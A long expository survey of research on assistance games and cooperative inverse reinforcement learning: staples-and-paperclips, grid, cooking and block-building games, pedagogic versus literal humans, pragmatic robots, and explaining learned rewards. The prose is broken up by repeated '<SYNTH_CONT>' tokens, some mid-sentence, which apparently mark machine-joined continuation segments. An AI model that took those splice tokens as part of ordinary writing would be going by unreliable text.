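| (2, 0) | 0.98 | θ is above 0.5 | 90 paperclips | 44.1 | 45.08 |

After two staples, the robot can infer only that θ is below 0.5. The average of the remaining values is 0.25. At that value, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she has no preference, because only an expert with no preference would do that, and it makes 50 of each. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

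With a stronger preference for staples, the lesson isn't worth giving. Two staples from her followed by 90 from the robot are worth 92(1 − θ) in total, and one of each followed by 50 of each is always worth 51. The two are equal when

$$92(1 - \theta) = 51, \quad \text{so} \quad \theta = \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446$$

The same reasoning for paperclips gives 92θ = 51, so θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these two values, her best choice is to make one of each, whereas an expert would do so only at θ = 0.5.

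The robot has no reason to change its replies when it takes her teaching into account. After two staples, it believes θ is below 41/92, and 90 staples are still the best choice. After one of each, the possible values of θ are spread evenly around 0.5, and 50 of each are best. Each policy is therefore a *best response* to the other, meaning neither player could earn more by changing only their own policy. A robot that still expected an expert would also make the right supplies, although it would be wrong about why she made one of each.

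The average gain is small. Only 11 per cent of the possible values of θ lie between the two thresholds, and averaged over all values the total reward rises from 69 to about 69.3. To get this gain, the person must know θ precisely enough to tell 0.49 from 0.44, and she must predict what the robot will do after each choice. In the published reviews of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper, one reviewer found it strange to assume that both players know the probabilities of the different values of θ. The example would go differently with another prior. If the robot assumes that most people strongly prefer paperclips and that this person chooses carelessly, it may still favour paperclips after she makes one of each. It would then make 90 paperclips, the worst of the three outcomes for her.

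### The three theorems

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' first theorem concerns how hard assistance games are to solve. When two cooperating players each have private information, their best joint plan is extremely hard to compute in general, because each must allow for everything the other may have seen. In an assistance game, θ is the only private information. The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. Before each move, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. In the office game, the rule would be to make two staples if θ is below 41/92, one staple and one paperclip if it is between 41/92 and 51/92, and two paperclips if it is higher.

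The coordinator is a single decision maker facing a hidden θ, so finding the best pair of policies becomes a POMDP with one hidden state for each combination of world state and θ. There is therefore always a best pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

The second theorem applies to *apprenticeship* games, in which the person helps only during a learning phase and the robot then works alone in a deployment phase. The robot's best policy in deployment is to act as if θ were the mean of its belief. In the office game, the expected value of 90 staples is 90 × (1 − the mean of θ), so only the mean matters. For example, if the person makes two staples whenever θ is below one third, a robot that sees her make two staples should act as if θ were one sixth. The mean is enough because the robot will learn nothing more about θ. If it could still ask a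 question, the width of its belief would also matter.

According to the third theorem, in some games an expert demonstration is not the person's best response to a robot that expects one. The office game is the proof. A robot that uses IRL assumes that the person ignores it when she acts, and this gives her a reason to take its learning into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly, even if those demonstrations earn less reward.

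The arithmetic above is enough to prove this theorem, though one reviewer objected that its proof was unsound. Another asked whether the result arises only because the person and the robot can make different things, and in this game it does. If the person could also choose between 90 staples, 90 paperclips and 50 of each, an expert with θ = 0.49 would choose 50 of each, and the robot could copy her. If the robot could make only two items, it would again do no better than to copy her. But the theorem states only that such games exist, and in the accompanying experiment both players move in the same way.

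### The grid experiment

The experiment takes place on a grid where some regions are worth more than others. The reward at each square is a weighted sum, with weights θ, of smooth bumps called *features*, whose centres both players know. In the first half of the game, the demonstrator steers the robot from the middle of the grid. In the second half, the robot starts from a random square and steers itself.

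An expert goes straight to the best region and stays there, so the robot learns where the highest reward is and little else. To find a more instructive path, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the fact that the robot's IRL algorithm looks for a θ that explains how much of each feature the demonstration collected. Their demonstrator picks the path τ that maximizes

$$\phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta \, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

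where φ(τ) is the amount of each feature that the path collects. The first term is the reward along the path. The second is a penalty for differing from φ_θ, the amounts that the robot would expect on average from somebody with this θ, and η sets how much the penalty matters. In one example with two good regions, the resulting path visits both, and the robot's picture of the map becomes much more accurate.

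The researchers drew 500 reward parameters at random for maps with 3 or 10 features and tried both kinds of demonstration on each. Instructive demonstrations did better on every measure, including *regret*, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ. On the two measures of how well the robot recovered the reward, the advantage was larger with 3 features. This may be because one path can give more information about three numbers than about ten.

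They then varied how rational the robot expected the demonstrator to be, using a parameter that plays the role of β. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing, since it thinks people with different θs act alike. A robot that expects perfection thinks everyone with the same favourite region will take the same path, so it can't learn from the path what the demonstrator thinks of the rest of the map. Regret was lowest in between, where the robot expects paths to vary with θ in finer ways and the demonstrator can use those differences to teach it.

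Every demonstration was computed by a program with access to θ, the features and the robot's learning algorithm, and no person took part. One reviewer wrote that the paper needed real experimental results to be convincing. Another asked whether the experts did badly only because they gave a single demonstration. That may explain part of the gap, I think, since experts starting from several places would reveal more of the map.

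### Solving larger games

A practical drawback of the first theorem is that the coordinator must choose among all the rules that assign an action to every θ. With $|A^H|$ human actions and $|\Theta|$ reward parameters, there are $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ such rules. If there are three actions, he has 9 rules to consider for two possible θs and 729 for six. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) remove this factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

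Their method relies on the person knowing everything relevant, including θ. While the planner evaluates a plan for the robot, it already knows how the robot would reply to each of her actions. It can therefore work out her best action for each θ directly and ignore all the other rules. In the office game, a planner that considers the replies in the table compares 46.92, 51.00 and 45.08 for θ = 0.49 and keeps only one of each. In general, the value of a robot plan σ in a state s, which here includes θ, is

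$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s') \, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

where $a^R$ is the robot's action now and $v(a^H)$ is its plan for what to do after she takes action $a^H$. The maximum over her actions replaces the search over rules. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal.

The new method was tested on a cooking game in which both players prepare ingredients and only the person knows the recipe. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds, about 3,500 times faster. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved games with up to six recipes in under half a second. The new method also works for people who make mistakes. Instead of assuming that the person takes the best action, the planner can average over the actions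 she might take, using any rule that bases each action's probability on the actions' values, such as the Boltzmann formula.

The solutions to these games include teaching that nobody programmed. In one game, the person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the robot starts by preparing the meat, which both need. Someone who acts as if the robot knew her goal may prepare bread, which both also need. In the optimal solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. The robot infers from her waiting that she doesn't want soup. Preparing bread for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup seems to distinguish the recipes just as well, so the planner may have settled on one of several conventions, and a real person has no way of knowing which.

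Malik and colleagues also checked what happens when the robot has the wrong model of the person. The table gives the share of simulated four-recipe games in which the person and robot made the right recipe.

| The person's behaviour | Robot expects a perfect teacher | Robot expects an error-prone teacher | Robot expects a perfect non-teacher | Robot expects an error-prone non-teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
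| Teaches, no errors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Teaches, some errors | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Doesn't teach, no errors | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Doesn't teach, some errors | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

In this game, most of the benefit came from the person choosing informative actions, and little came from the robot expecting her to. A robot that expected no teaching and no errors still succeeded every time with a perfect teacher.

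In a pilot study, 12 people played the cooking game with two virtual robots, one planned with each model of the person. Overall, the robot that expected teaching was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08). It did clearly better with five recipes and about the same with fewer. Ten participants preferred it, but the experimenters had told them which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer", so the labels may have influenced their behaviour and ratings. Many participants said they acted much the same way with both robots, and one said she always picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible.

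### Showing and doing

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives better evidence that people teach in this way. In its example, someone cooking a chicken washes her hands after touching the raw meat, and if she is teaching a beginner, she also makes sure that he sees her do it.

Their model of a teacher starts with an observer who assumes that she is simply doing the task. The teacher then favours whatever path j would make this observer most confident of the true reward function R:

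$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

A teacher with a higher α more reliably picks the most informative path. This teacher is much like the instructive demonstrator on the grid, except that the formula has no separate term for the reward the teacher gives up.

Ho and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 60 people recruited online. In the first, people moved across a grid with three possible goals. The researchers told some of them to reach a goal and others to show a partner where it was, with a bonus that depended on how well the partner did. Some routes made the destination clear sooner than others, which might look at first like routes to a different goal. For two of the goals, people had three attempts each. Those showing a partner took the more revealing route 1.8 times on average, compared with 1.05 for those just trying to reach the goal.

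The second experiment used coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or took away 2 points, white tiles were always safe, and a yellow tile ended the round with a reward. People doing the task took efficient routes to the yellow tile, while people demonstrating it wandered over every safe colour, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available and stepped back and forth between safe colours. The demonstrators returned to tiles they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people doing the task. When Ho and colleagues gave both sets of paths to a standard IRL algorithm, it learned the true rewards better from the demonstrators' paths, although it was not designed to account for teaching.

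These results support the prediction that users will depart from expert behaviour, but unlike the human in the office game, the participants did not have to give up reward to teach. Extra steps on safe tiles did not lower their score, and the two groups won about the same number of points. The experiment shows that people teach when doing so doesn't reduce their reward, but it remains unclear how much reward they would give up to teach.

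Wandering and stepping back and forth can also mislead a robot. In later work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that such demonstrations depend on a shared understanding that the actor means to convey something as well as to perform the action. Without that understanding, a robot might conclude that the human enjoys walking in circles. The next section discusses how a robot should interpret actions that it knows are meant to teach.

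She might prefer to explain the rule in words. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compares language with demonstrations in a cooperative teaching game where teacher and learner may perceive different things. Differences in perception made language less effective than they made demonstrations. For example, a robot that can't distinguish purple from cyan can't use the instruction "avoid purple", but it can still learn a safe route from a demonstrated path around the purple tiles. However, demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance.

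### The fewest demonstrations that suffice

In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) look for the smallest set of demonstrations from which an IRL algorithm can learn to act as well as the teacher. This is a problem in *machine teaching*, which starts from what a learner should end up knowing and works back to the training data.

The learner doesn't need the exact reward function. Many reward functions lead to the same best policy, and any of them will do, apart from trivial ones that value everything equally. Each demonstrated action narrows down the possibilities. When an expert in the office game makes two staples instead of one of each, she shows that 2(1 − θ) is at least 1, and so that θ is at most 0.5. With several features and a list of weights w, an expert who takes action a in state s instead of action b shows that

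$$w^\top \left( \mu^{(s,a)} - \mu^{(s,b)} \right) \geq 0$$

where μ is the discounted total of each feature that she can expect after that action. Each such inequality cuts the space of possible weights in two and discards one side. The teacher's task is to find the fewest demonstrations that together make all the necessary cuts.

How much a learner can infer from a demonstration can depend heavily on where it starts. In one small grid of white and grey squares, every move carries a penalty, and the penalty is larger for grey squares. From one starting square, the expert's path shows that grey is no better than white, but the two could still be equally bad. From the top right corner, the best path detours around a grey square, and the learner can infer everything it needs from this single demonstration.

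Choosing the fewest demonstrations is a case of *set cover*, a computer science problem that is hard to solve exactly. Brown and Niekum use the usual shortcut of repeatedly adding the demonstration that supplies the most missing cuts. For a related learner that copies actions without inferring a reward, *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) shows that finding the smallest set is just as hard, and that the shortcut produces a set larger by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of actions.

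On random grids of 81 squares with eight features, Brown and Niekum's method chose 17 single actions on average. A learner that saw them made the wrong move in under 1 per cent of squares. An earlier method, designed to shrink the estimated volume of the remaining possibilities, stopped after about eight actions and left the learner wrong in 19 per cent of squares. It also took nearly three hours, while Brown and Niekum's took about one second.

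The 17 actions are a benchmark for teaching. No ordinary user could be expected to find them, because the program that chose them knew the true weights, the features and the best action everywhere. So Brown and Niekum used the method to judge robots that choose their own questions. On random grids, a robot that asked about the situations where it risked the worst mistakes came close to the benchmark. A robot that asked where it was least sure what the expert would do ended up no better than one that asked at random.

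### An agent that shapes what the person can reveal

In the office game, when the person made two staples, the robot could not tell whether she loved staples or barely preferred them. Giving her the robot's own options would have solved this without any teaching. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies agents that can change the person's situation in this way.

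In their game, the agent commits to a policy at the start of each episode, and the person sees it before she chooses her own. If the agent controls the doors in a maze, its policy determines the layout she has to walk through. Her path through one layout fits many reward functions, some of which her path through another rules out. She only needs to respond well to the layout she is given, not to teach.

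Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the human responds optimally and the agent can set the transition probabilities however it likes, some setting will make her response reveal the whole reward function, except for its scale and zero point. To see how this is possible, suppose she values water at 0, tea at 0.6 and coffee at 1. Her choices of coffee over tea and tea over water reveal only the order of her preferences. But if the agent offers her either tea or a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of coffee and otherwise water, she will be indifferent, which fixes the value of tea relative to the other two.

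The agent must already suspect 0.6 to offer the right gamble. The theorem therefore lets it check a guess in one episode, but the agent still needs a way to find good guesses. Kleine Büning and colleagues' algorithm picks a reward function that fits all her responses so far, plays the policy that would be best if that guess were right, and adds what her next response reveals. They concede that being able to set any transition probabilities is a very strong assumption, and that an agent can often cooperate perfectly without identifying the reward exactly.

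The test of the approach used a seven-by-seven maze with three rewards hidden from the agent. At each step, the agent could unlock two of the four doors around a cart, and a simulated partner tried to move it. After a few episodes, the agent lost much less reward than one that had learned only from the partner's behaviour in the first maze. When the partner made mistakes and the agent saw only the paths taken, more paths through the same maze helped somewhat, but paths through new mazes helped much more.

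The method requires less teaching from the person, but she must know the agent's whole policy before she moves. A person who unexpectedly finds a door locked may turn back, and the agent could mistake her surprise for a preference. Kleine Büning and colleagues leave for future work the case where the person sees only the agent's actions.

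## How an agent should read a teacher's actions in a block-building game

In the office game, a robot that expected an expert still made the right supplies when the person was teaching it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac analyse a game in which misreading the person has worse results. A person who wants one of two shapes can't get it from a robot that takes her actions literally, whatever she does.

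The person and the robot take turns placing four blocks, and only she knows which of two shapes, A or L, she wants. The robot learns nothing from her first block, because both shapes need it and she doesn't care where the shape stands or which way it faces. The robot puts a second block on top of the first, which also fits both shapes. Each player now has one block left. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side of the stack, while shape L needs one at the side and one on top. The players gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one.

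| Her block | Robot's block | Reward if she wants A | Reward if she wants L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

A literal robot assumes that she builds as if she were alone. Someone alone who wants A puts her block at the side. Someone who wants L needs one block in each place and can start with either, so the robot expects her to start at the side half the time. If $b$ is the robot's belief in A before she moves, its belief after a side placement is

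$$b_{\text{new}}(A) = \frac{b \cdot 1}{b \cdot 1 + (1-b) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ starts at 0.2, her side placement raises it to one third. The robot then expects 0.67 points from adding another block at the side and 1.33 from adding one on top, so it adds one on top and completes L. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted L and would have completed it with a block at the side.

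In the coffee example, the robot learned more from a choice when it assumed that the person chose carefully. That assumption doesn't help here because the formula already assumes a person who never makes mistakes, and even a perfect builder of L starts at the side half the time. Whenever $b$ is below one third, the new belief stays below one half and she can't get A. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning that nothing she does can correct it before it acts.

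### From a solitary person to a pragmatic robot

Lazarski and Fisac's solution is a sequence of four models, in which each player responds to the one before. The first model is the solitary person just described, and the second is the literal robot that expects her behaviour. This robot makes occasional mistakes according to the Boltzmann formula. With a rationality of 1 and $b$ = 0.2, it follows a side block with another side block 34 per cent of the time, and a top block with another top block 12 per cent of the time.

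The third model is a pedagogic person, who predicts these replies before she chooses. Her expected rewards are:

| She wants | If she places at the side | If she places on top |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 0.34 = 0.68 | −2 × 0.12 = −0.24 |
| L | 2 × 0.66 = 1.32 | 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 |

A person building L alone has no reason to prefer the top or the side. A pedagogic person building L prefers the top, because the literal robot is less likely to spoil L after she places a block there. If she wants A, she prefers the side.

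The fourth model is a *pragmatic* robot, one that reads her actions as those of a pedagogic person. If she chooses perfectly, she places at the side with probability 1 when she wants A and probability 0 when she wants L. After a side placement, the robot's belief in A is therefore

$$\frac{0.2 \cdot 1}{0.2 \cdot 1 + 0.8 \cdot 0} = 1$$

The robot adds its own block at the side and completes A. The same two signals work for any starting belief strictly between 0 and 1, so she doesn't need to know the robot's.

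Someone who wants A acts exactly as she did before, but the robot draws a different conclusion from her action because it now expects that anyone who wanted L would put their block on top.

The signal depends on the literal robot's mistakes. If the pedagogic person pictured a literal robot that never erred, she would expect it to complete L whichever placement she chose, so she would have no reason to prefer either. If she imagines a robot with a rationality of 10 instead of 1, her preference for the top when she wants L shrinks from 0.44 points to about 0.0025. Her own rationality would then have to exceed roughly 545 before the pragmatic robot, seeing a side block, assigned A a higher probability than L.

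Even when she imagines the error-prone robot, she has to choose quite carefully. A side placement leaves the pragmatic robot's belief in A at 0.31 if her rationality is 1, 0.53 if it is 3, and 0.95 if it is 10. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this belief approaches 1 as her rationality grows without limit, but that doesn't show that an ordinary person could send the signal.

The payoffs also show that once the pragmatic robot trusts the signals, it puts its block at the side whatever she does. That completes A if she placed her block at the side, and L if she placed it on top. A robot that always put its block at the side, without modeling her at all, would do as well from this position. The literal robot does change its move in response to hers, and each time it cancels her choice. The example is good evidence that literal inference can take control away from a person, but weaker evidence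 that she needs a robot with a sophisticated theory of her mind to get it back.

### When one round of reasoning is enough

Stopping after four models doesn't generally give the best pair of policies, but Lazarski and Fisac prove that it does when two conditions hold. First, no action can be best for the pedagogic person under two different goals. Second, after the person signals the goal, the pair must still be able to earn as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

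The block game meets both conditions, since the pair earns the maximum of 2 points for either shape. No pair can earn more than one in which both players know the goal, and here the person and robot earn just as much. This remains true in longer games, because the robot knows the goal after one move and can use it from then on.

A program can check both conditions by going through the combinations of goals, human actions and robot actions, which takes far less work than solving the full POMDP. But the conditions rule out many games. The office game doesn't qualify, because signalling lowered the person's score by 0.02 points. Each goal also needs its own signal, so one move can't separate more goals than there are actions. If the person could want any of three shapes, her two possible placements wouldn't be enough. Lazarski and Fisac leave games with shared signals to later work.

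They also exclude odd moves, such as putting a block far from the stack, because such moves are very unlikely under either goal. They expect a robot that saw one to lose confidence and usually do nothing. Their tests calculate beliefs for the two-shape game at different priors and levels of rationality, with no human participants.

### A cooking game with an error-prone teacher

Fisac had worked on the same problem nine years earlier with another group. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, looked for a pair of policies that fit each other instead of stopping after a fixed number of models. The person chooses her action according to the Boltzmann formula,

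$$P(a^H \mid s, b, a^R, \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta \, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)\big)$$

where $b$ is the robot's belief and $a^R$ is the robot's move, which she sees before choosing her own. $Q$ is the reward that the team can expect if she takes action $a^H$. It includes the benefit of a better-informed robot, so its value depends on how the robot will interpret her action. The robot's interpretation depends in turn on the probabilities in the formula. The program solves for both together, working backwards from the end of the game.

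The person teaches only as far as teaching helps with the task. She also has to know what the robot believes. Fisac and colleagues assume she can work this out from its behaviour, and they treat her misjudgements as part of the randomness in her choices.

Their game, ChefWorld, has three ingredients. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toasted bread. Either player can chop or slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread, so the person depends on its help. In one example, she wants soup, but the robot at first believes she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. A pedagogic person who wanted salad would have added spinach, so the pragmatic robot switches to soup. The literal robot sees the same actions but doesn't switch, because it expects her to act as if it already knew the recipe.

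The researchers then simulated games with four recipes, all equally likely at first. The table gives the share of games in which the pair made the right recipe.

| The person's rationality | Literal robot, person doesn't teach | Pragmatic robot, person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

The advantage is very large except at the lowest rationality, where neither pair does well. But both players change between the columns, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from the robot's interpretation. The crossed comparison in the previous section suggests that most of it comes from the teaching.

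Waiting is also a risky signal, since some people just wait a lot. Malik and colleagues tested this by giving some of their simulated cooks a habit of waiting. Teams still did much better when the cook taught, and teaching reduced the damage from her errors and habits. But the cooks with the habit were still teaching, so the test didn't cover a person who waits only because she is checking her phone and means nothing by it.

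### When the person isn't teaching

A robot can lose more by wrongly assuming that a person is teaching it than by wrongly assuming that she isn't. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate this with a robot that knows pavement is fine to walk on but doesn't know about grass. If grass is also fine, a literal person walks on either equally often, while a pedagogic one always chooses the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, sees her on the pavement and concludes that grass is forbidden. But she may be a literal person who happened to choose the pavement.

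Milli and Dragan prove a ranking that holds in every game where the two players share the same payoff. Let $H_0$ be the literal person and $R_0$ the robot that responds best to her. Let $H_1$ be the pedagogic person and $R_1$ the pragmatic robot that responds best to *her*. If $U$ is the payoff of a pair,

$$U(H_1, R_1) \geq U(H_1, R_0) \geq U(H_0, R_0) \geq U(H_0, R_1)$$

The first inequality holds because $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$. The second holds because the pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal person does. The third holds because $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$. The person doesn't need to be an ideal teacher for these to hold, as long as her attempts to teach don't make things worse.

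The block game gives the ranking concrete values. Suppose 20 per cent of people want A, as the robot believes, and nobody makes mistakes.

| Person | Robot | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches | Pragmatic | 2.0 |
| Teaches | Literal | 1.6 |
| Doesn't teach | Literal | 1.6 |
| Doesn't teach | Pragmatic | 1.2 |

The literal robot always builds L, so it satisfies only the 80 per cent who want L. The pragmatic robot builds A for everyone who wants it. But someone who wants L and isn't teaching starts at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds her the wrong shape.

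The ranking doesn't imply that a robot should always be literal. In this example, the pragmatic robot does better on average if more than half of the people who want L are teaching. That threshold depends on the prior, and is (1 − 3b)/(1 − b) when $b$ is below one third. If only one person in a hundred wants A, 98 per cent of the others must teach for the pragmatic robot to do as well as the literal one.

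Milli and Dragan then tested both kinds of robot on real demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment, using the paths of both the participants who were doing the task and those who were teaching it. Each robot had to guess which of the eight possible combinations of safe and dangerous colours the participant had been given. Earlier researchers had fitted both robots' models of people to these same demonstrations.

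As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot was with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one when both worked with people who were teaching, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. When Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better, as expected.

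Part of the explanation seems to be that not everyone told to teach does so. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the people just doing the task, but the pedagogic model was for only 70.0 per cent of those told to teach. When simulated teachers followed the pedagogic model only 70 per cent of the time, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

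A second simulation let each person mix the two styles from one step to the next. The pragmatic robot was 97 per cent accurate when everyone used an equal mixture, which fitted the group best, but 90 per cent accurate when each person used the mixture that best fitted her own behaviour. The differences between people therefore mattered, but at 90 per cent the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in unidentified ways, and that the literal robot is more robust to these departures too.

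An obvious remedy is to give the pragmatic robot a better model of people. They tried this with the mixed model, which predicted the demonstrations much better, but the robot's guesses did not improve. They also show that a model can be better at predicting actions and worse at inferring goals. Their example has two goals and three actions. The goals could belong to a coffee drinker and a tea drinker, who each either reach for their own tin or fill the kettle. In nine mornings, the coffee drinker takes her tin twice and fills the kettle once, and the tea drinker takes hers four times and fills the kettle twice.

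The first model correctly expects each drinker to fill the kettle a third of the time. The second wrongly expects the tea drinker to fill it two thirds of the time. The first model therefore gives the nine actions four times the probability that the second does. But suppose a robot starts out considering the two drinkers equally likely and sees the kettle being filled. With the first model it learns nothing about who is filling it. With the second it thinks the tea drinker is more likely, which is right two times out of three. The probability the robot gives to the correct sequence of drinkers over all nine mornings is 0.125 with the first model and 0.148 with the second.

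This example works only because the robot's prior is wrong. Six of the nine mornings belonged to the tea drinker, and the second model's error happens to compensate for the wrong prior. With the right prior, the first model would be better at both jobs. In the tile experiment, the eight colour combinations seem to have come up equally often, so a wrong prior probably can't explain why the better model didn't help.

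The experiment has other limits as a test of pragmatic robots. Each group had only about 30 people. They believed that another person would learn from them, and they never saw how a learner interpreted their demonstrations. Someone working beside a robot could notice when it misunderstood her and teach differently the next time.

### The case for a more responsive robot

Lazarski and Fisac answer this objection briefly. They argue that pragmatic reading makes the robot respond more to what the person does, and so gives her more control over the outcome, even if the robot's model of her is inaccurate.

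This is a good answer for the people who want A. The literal robot averages 1.6, but one person in five never gets her shape and can't do anything about it. With the pragmatic robot, she can get either shape, and if she gets the wrong one, she can try the other placement next time. In a game that people play repeatedly, a robot they can learn to steer may well be worth some early mistakes.

The reply is also stronger when the robot's prior is wrong. Suppose half of people want A, but the robot starts out giving A a probability of 0.2. The literal robot keeps building L and averages 1.0. The pragmatic robot averages 1.5 even if nobody teaches, because it satisfies everyone who wants A and half of those who want L. With people who don't teach, it does better than the literal robot whenever more than a third of them want A. Milli and Dragan's ranking depends on the assumption that the literal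 robot is the best response to a literal person, which doesn't hold when the robot's prior is wrong.

But more control is useful only to a person who knows what her actions will do. Someone who wants L but doesn't know about the signals might happen to start at the side. The literal robot would give her L, but the pragmatic robot treats her placement as a message, and she ends up with A.

Lazarski and Fisac add that pragmatic reading reduces the known tendency of literal robots to be overconfident. But in their own game, it can make a robot more overconfident. After a side placement by someone who isn't teaching, the correct belief in A is one third, but the pragmatic robot's belief is close to 1. They also don't explain why the pragmatic robot gained nothing in the tile experiment, even from people who were trying to teach.

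### Agreeing on what an action means

A pragmatic robot and a pedagogic person also have to interpret signals the same way. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who can press a blue or a red button to make a robot fetch a blue or a red object. Matching the colors seems natural, but the reverse would work equally well if both expected it. Fisac and colleagues' mathematics allows either convention, and they hope that people and robots will settle on whichever one stands out, much as two strangers who had to meet without arranging a time might both choose noon.

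The block game leaves less room for confusion. If a top block meant A, the pair could never earn more than 0 when she wanted A, because A has no place for a block on top. The task therefore favours one convention, which Lazarski and Fisac's ladder reaches by starting from what a person would do alone. That gives a designer a reason to prefer signals that also advance the task. Even so, someone who wants L has to realise that starting at the side, which would be sensible if she were alone, will now be misunderstood.

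A robot could instead try to learn how each person communicates. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether three language models from 2025 could do this in another block-building game, with written instructions. One speaker, Pia, left out a colour or a number only when the builder could safely copy it from the previous structure. The other, Lisa, left out the same amount of detail, but copying gave the wrong structure for eight of her twelve vague instructions. After each attempt, the model saw what the speaker had meant.

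The models earned 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question first. The best policy was to guess with Pia and ask with Lisa, because copying would lose an average of 3.3 points on Lisa's vague instructions, while asking would gain 5. None of the models did this. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions and got 73 per cent of the structures right. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about 12 questions of each speaker, and Claude Opus 4.5 asked 8.5 of Pia and 9.5 of Lisa. These two got more structures right, 86 and 89 per cent respectively, but lost points on many questions whose answers they could have inferred.

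In a separate test where the models rated their confidence, all three were less confident about Lisa's vague instructions than about Pia's, though the difference was small for Claude. The models had some evidence about which speaker they were dealing with, but mostly failed to act on it. Human builders did adapt, and those who asked any questions did so in 37 per cent of rounds with Lisa and 28 per cent with Pia, even though they never received an answer.

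Learning a person's style takes repeated rounds with feedback, and a household robot may do something that matters before it gets them. The designer can avoid this delay by telling the person how the robot will interpret her actions. In the block game, the designer would only need to tell her to put her block on top if she wants L. She loses nothing by following this instruction, and doing so raises the average reward with the pragmatic robot from 1.2 to 2. No instruction could help her get A from the literal robot.

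In other games, such as Malik and colleagues' cooking game, it may be enough to keep the literal robot and encourage the person to teach. Milli and Dragan favour this approach, and suggest that simpler robots may be better if people find them easier to teach. People may also be able to learn the robot's side of the convention. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) reports that people doing a simulated time-critical task could work out what an assistant's alerts left unsaid, and preferred an assistant that relied on them to do so.

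The designer has to be specific when telling the teacher about the robot. Calling it a "student", as Malik and colleagues did in their pilot study, doesn't explain how it will interpret a pause.

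## Explaining the learned objective back to the person

A person who knows how a robot interprets her actions still can't teach it well unless she knows what it has concluded so far. In the office game she can work this out, because she knows the robot's prior and only has to follow one update. In the longer cooking game, the best action depends on the robot's belief at that moment, and Fisac and colleagues assumed she could infer this belief from its behaviour.

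Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, doubt that people can always follow another agent's belief through a long interaction, so they propose that the agent report what it has learned. If the person can see the gaps in that knowledge, she can aim her teaching at them. The approach takes its name from Sanneman and Shah (2023), *Transparent Value Alignment*.

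An agent can explain what it believes, why it believes it, or how it interprets the person's choices. The coffee drinker from the first section shows why the difference matters. Suppose the robot thinks she is equally likely to prefer coffee or tea, and assumes that she chooses carefully (β = 5). One morning she reaches for the tea, and the robot becomes 99.3 per cent sure that she prefers tea.

If the robot tells her what it believes, she learns that it has made a mistake and can deliberately reach for the coffee the next day. That only brings the robot back to even odds. She has to reach for the coffee on another morning before the robot becomes 99.3 per cent sure of the right answer.

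If the robot also tells her that it believes this because of the morning she took the tea, she can answer that the tea was for a guest. The robot can then discard the evidence from that morning and return to even odds at once.

If the robot explains how it interprets her choices, the person learns that it assumes she almost never picks the wrong tin. She can reply that she is half asleep at that hour. With β = 1, her choice that morning makes the robot only 73 per cent sure that she wants tea. The correction also applies to her choices on all other mornings.

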